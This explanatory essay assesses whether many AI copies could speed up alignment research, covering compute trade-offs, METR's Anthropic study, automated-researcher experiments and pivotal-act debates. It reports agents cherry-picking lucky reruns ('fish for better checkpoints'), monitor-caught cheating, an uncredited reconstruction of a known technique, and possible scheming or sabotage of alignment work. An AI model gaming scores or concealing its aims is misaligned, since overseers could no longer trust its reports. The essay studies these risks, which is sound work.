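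The idea still had support after the team ended. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith among those who have argued that alignment will need AI's help. OpenAI now aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can make progress on both alignment and deep learning, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

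### Which results people can check

Much of alignment research is ordinary engineering, such as debugging code or collecting training data. Copies that are good at software could do this part first. It is less clear how anyone could tell whether the rest of their work was right.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sets the goal of an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He separates empirical research, which produces results that people can test, from conceptual research, which depends more on argument. A team can test whether a new training method makes a model lie less often, but it can't safely test whether a model that behaves well today would still do so if it were powerful enough to seize control, because a failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

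Carlsmith therefore recommends automating empirical research first. If that goes well, it could help with the conceptual problems, for instance by producing better ways to detect models that hide their aims. He thinks automating alignment research has a real chance of success but could fail in many ways. People might accept bad research because they can't evaluate it, the AI might sabotage the work, or there might be too little time and computing power to finish it.

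As with other work, extra copies help most where a test can identify the good results. A developer can have ten thousand copies propose training methods, test the proposals and keep the best. If the copies instead write ten thousand arguments that a future system will be safe, someone still has to decide which arguments are sound.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which developers build agents for empirical alignment work and confirm that the agents are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They are concerned about tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement can let an agent's errors pass unnoticed. An honest agent can also make such errors, so ruling out scheming would not solve this problem.

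Progress in making AI more capable is easier to check than progress in aligning it. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by results such as revenue, while they have to judge alignment with their own fallible opinions. They can also try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but they may not be able to after a failed attempt to align it. If he is right, a larger workforce could speed up both kinds of research and still leave alignment further behind.

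### Researchers and experiments on the same chips

AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, and the copies would run on the same chips. If a developer used its whole cluster to run copies, they would have no computing power left for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt to describe how the two combine:

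software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Suppose that copies do all the labour and that a share x of the chips runs them. L is then proportional to x and C to 1 − x, and progress is fastest when x is 55%. The table compares other splits with the best one.

| Share of chips running copies | Progress relative to the best split |
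|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 55% | 100% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 99% | 25% |
| 100% | None |

Near the best split, the exact share hardly matters. If the developer runs more copies without reducing the computing for experiments, the formula gives diminishing returns like those described earlier, with λ equal to 0.55, so a thousand times as many copies make progress about 45 times as fast.

The formula assumes that labour can always substitute for experiments, for instance through more careful planning of each one. At the opposite extreme, each copy needs a fixed amount of hardware for its experiments, say one chip. In the earlier memory example, one chip could hold 11 copies of DeepSeek-V3, so a cluster of 100,000 chips could run 1.1 million copies if none of them ran experiments. If each copy also needs its own chip for experiments, the cluster can run about 92,000.

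Fitting more copies on each chip barely enlarges the workforce. A chip could hold 899 copies of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, about 80 times as many as of V3, but the cluster could support only about 99,900 working researchers, an increase of 9%. For research of this kind, the experiments limit the size of the workforce, so most disagreements about how much hardware a copy needs no longer matter.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that output grows more slowly than researchers' productivity. The company let METR study how much AI was speeding up its work, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the results. According to The Indian Express, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12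 times as productive as they would be without AI.

By Greenblatt's formula, 12 times as much labour would produce 3.9 times as much progress if computing for experiments stayed fixed. The rest of the gap may come from optimistic self-reports and from timing, because staff using an older model a few months earlier had reported only half that gain.

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as a research assistant, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Tadepalli argues that METR left out the computing used for experiments. A company has a strong reason to buy more computing for its researchers when they become more productive, and he calculates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found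 most informative.

### Thinking that has to happen in sequence

Some problems need a long chain of thought. *How large of an army could you make* argues that a billion people given one second to solve an International Mathematical Olympiad problem would have no chance, while one person given a billion seconds, or about 31 years, should find it easy. Research often builds on earlier research, so the post concludes that copies may need to think much faster than people to align a system far more capable than any human.

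Suppose a safety method depends on ten discoveries, each of which needs the one before it and takes a month of thought and a week of experiments. A researcher working at human speed would need about 370 days, and so would a million copies working at that speed. A single copy that thought 100 times as fast would finish in about 73 days, and would spend 70 of them waiting for experiments.

Extra copies could save some time by planning for each possible result while an experiment is running. If every experiment has three possible outcomes, planning one step ahead takes three copies, and planning ten steps ahead takes 59,049. A large workforce could do this, but only by listing the outcomes in advance. That is hardest in the research that matters most, where an unexpected result can change which question to ask next.

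Alignment experiments may also become slower. Some dangerous behaviour might appear only after an AI agent has worked on a task for days. If each test of a new method takes three days, an AI researcher that tries 30 methods in sequence needs three months for testing alone, however fast it thinks. Capabilities research may get quicker feedback, so safety work could fall behind even as it improves.

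### Automated researchers with a score to improve

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from research whose results a program can score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, gave AI agents ten known problems to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs), and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce these problems in small open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion weights.

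Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes training the model on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it to a forum that all five could read. For each test, the program calculated

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. It then took the geometric mean over three to five tests. A method that failed to improve the model on any one of them scored zero overall, and the program also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

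On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 per hour in model charges for each agent, five agents cost roughly $130 over that time, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours. (The $130 does not include the training chips.)

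The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not see how their ideas scored and then try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck in the scoring. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine the best ones.

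The study's main experiment always used five agents, so it doesn't measure how much adding more copies would help. When the researchers removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement instead of 23.3%. This suggests that copies benefit from reading one another's results, but each figure comes from a single run.

More agents might mostly have tried variations on the same idea. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. When the researchers accepted only ideas that a model rated as sufficiently new, the best method did much better on power seeking in an independent audit but worse on sycophancy. Giving the agents human ideas as starting points made no difference in a comparison of 30 runs with them and 30 without.

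In another test, close to what the three-step strategy needs, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent was optimising for that same audit, which covered only the ten known problems. Such an agent has no score to improve for problems that nobody has written a test for.

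### Projects without a score

Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what counts as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credits for chips to answer each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

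The agent completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. It had started with ideas much like theirs, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Within ten hours, it had given up its most ambitious goals on both projects.

More computing power would not have helped the agent, which left over half of its model budget unspent in both projects. More reviewers would probably not have helped either. AI reviewers had already criticised the drafts over dozens of rounds and found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The agent responded mostly by adding caveats to its existing results instead of designing the better experiments it needed.

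Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Still, repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced almost all the same failures. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* cites Amdahl's law and warns that even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts AI can do may bring little overall progress.

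Epoch AI's test falls between these two studies because its task has a clear score but requires a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had not seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, nearly four times the total training time for all 1,601 methods in Anthropic's study. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the original technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers accounted for how much its method slowed training.

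Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the lucky results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Most of the cheating that monitors caught in Anthropic's study was also of this kind. A larger workforce would make the problem worse. If a useless method's scores vary at random around zero in a bell curve, the best of 100 tries will be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero on average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Retesting the winners on fresh data would expose most of these flukes, but someone has to insist on it.

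Newer models that had probably seen the original paper during training still failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, without mentioning its source. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is still difficult for an agent that already has it, though they note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

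Together with the two NeurIPS projects, this suggests that improving the individual researcher would currently help open-ended work more than adding copies would. None of these experiments directly tested large groups of agents on such work, so one copy in a thousand might occasionally succeed where a single copy failed. A developer would still have to recognise that success among hundreds of confident but misleading reports.

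### When other developers build unsafe AI

Even if the copies solved alignment, other developers might not use the solution. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a future in which developers can build AI that follows its owner's intentions, but nobody carries out a pivotal act. More and more AI systems would then be able to improve themselves, and each would do what its owner wanted.

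*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reports that Byrnes, who doubted that the number of copies in the early months would matter much, reached a similar conclusion by a somewhat different route. A million obedient researchers could write and publish a safe training method. They could not make a competitor use it if it were slow or expensive to use, unless their owner told them to intervene and they had the means.

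The post's author hopes that governments will respond with a worldwide moratorium on building more such systems and enforce it with the aligned AI they already have. They could then use that AI to work on giving a more powerful system good values of its own. A commenter pointed out that "pivotal act" can mean taking control of the world permanently, or only stopping anyone else from doing so for the foreseeable future, which might be much easier. Either way, the copies' owner would need them to find and stop other people's projects. That job is very different from alignment research and would require far more trust in the copies.
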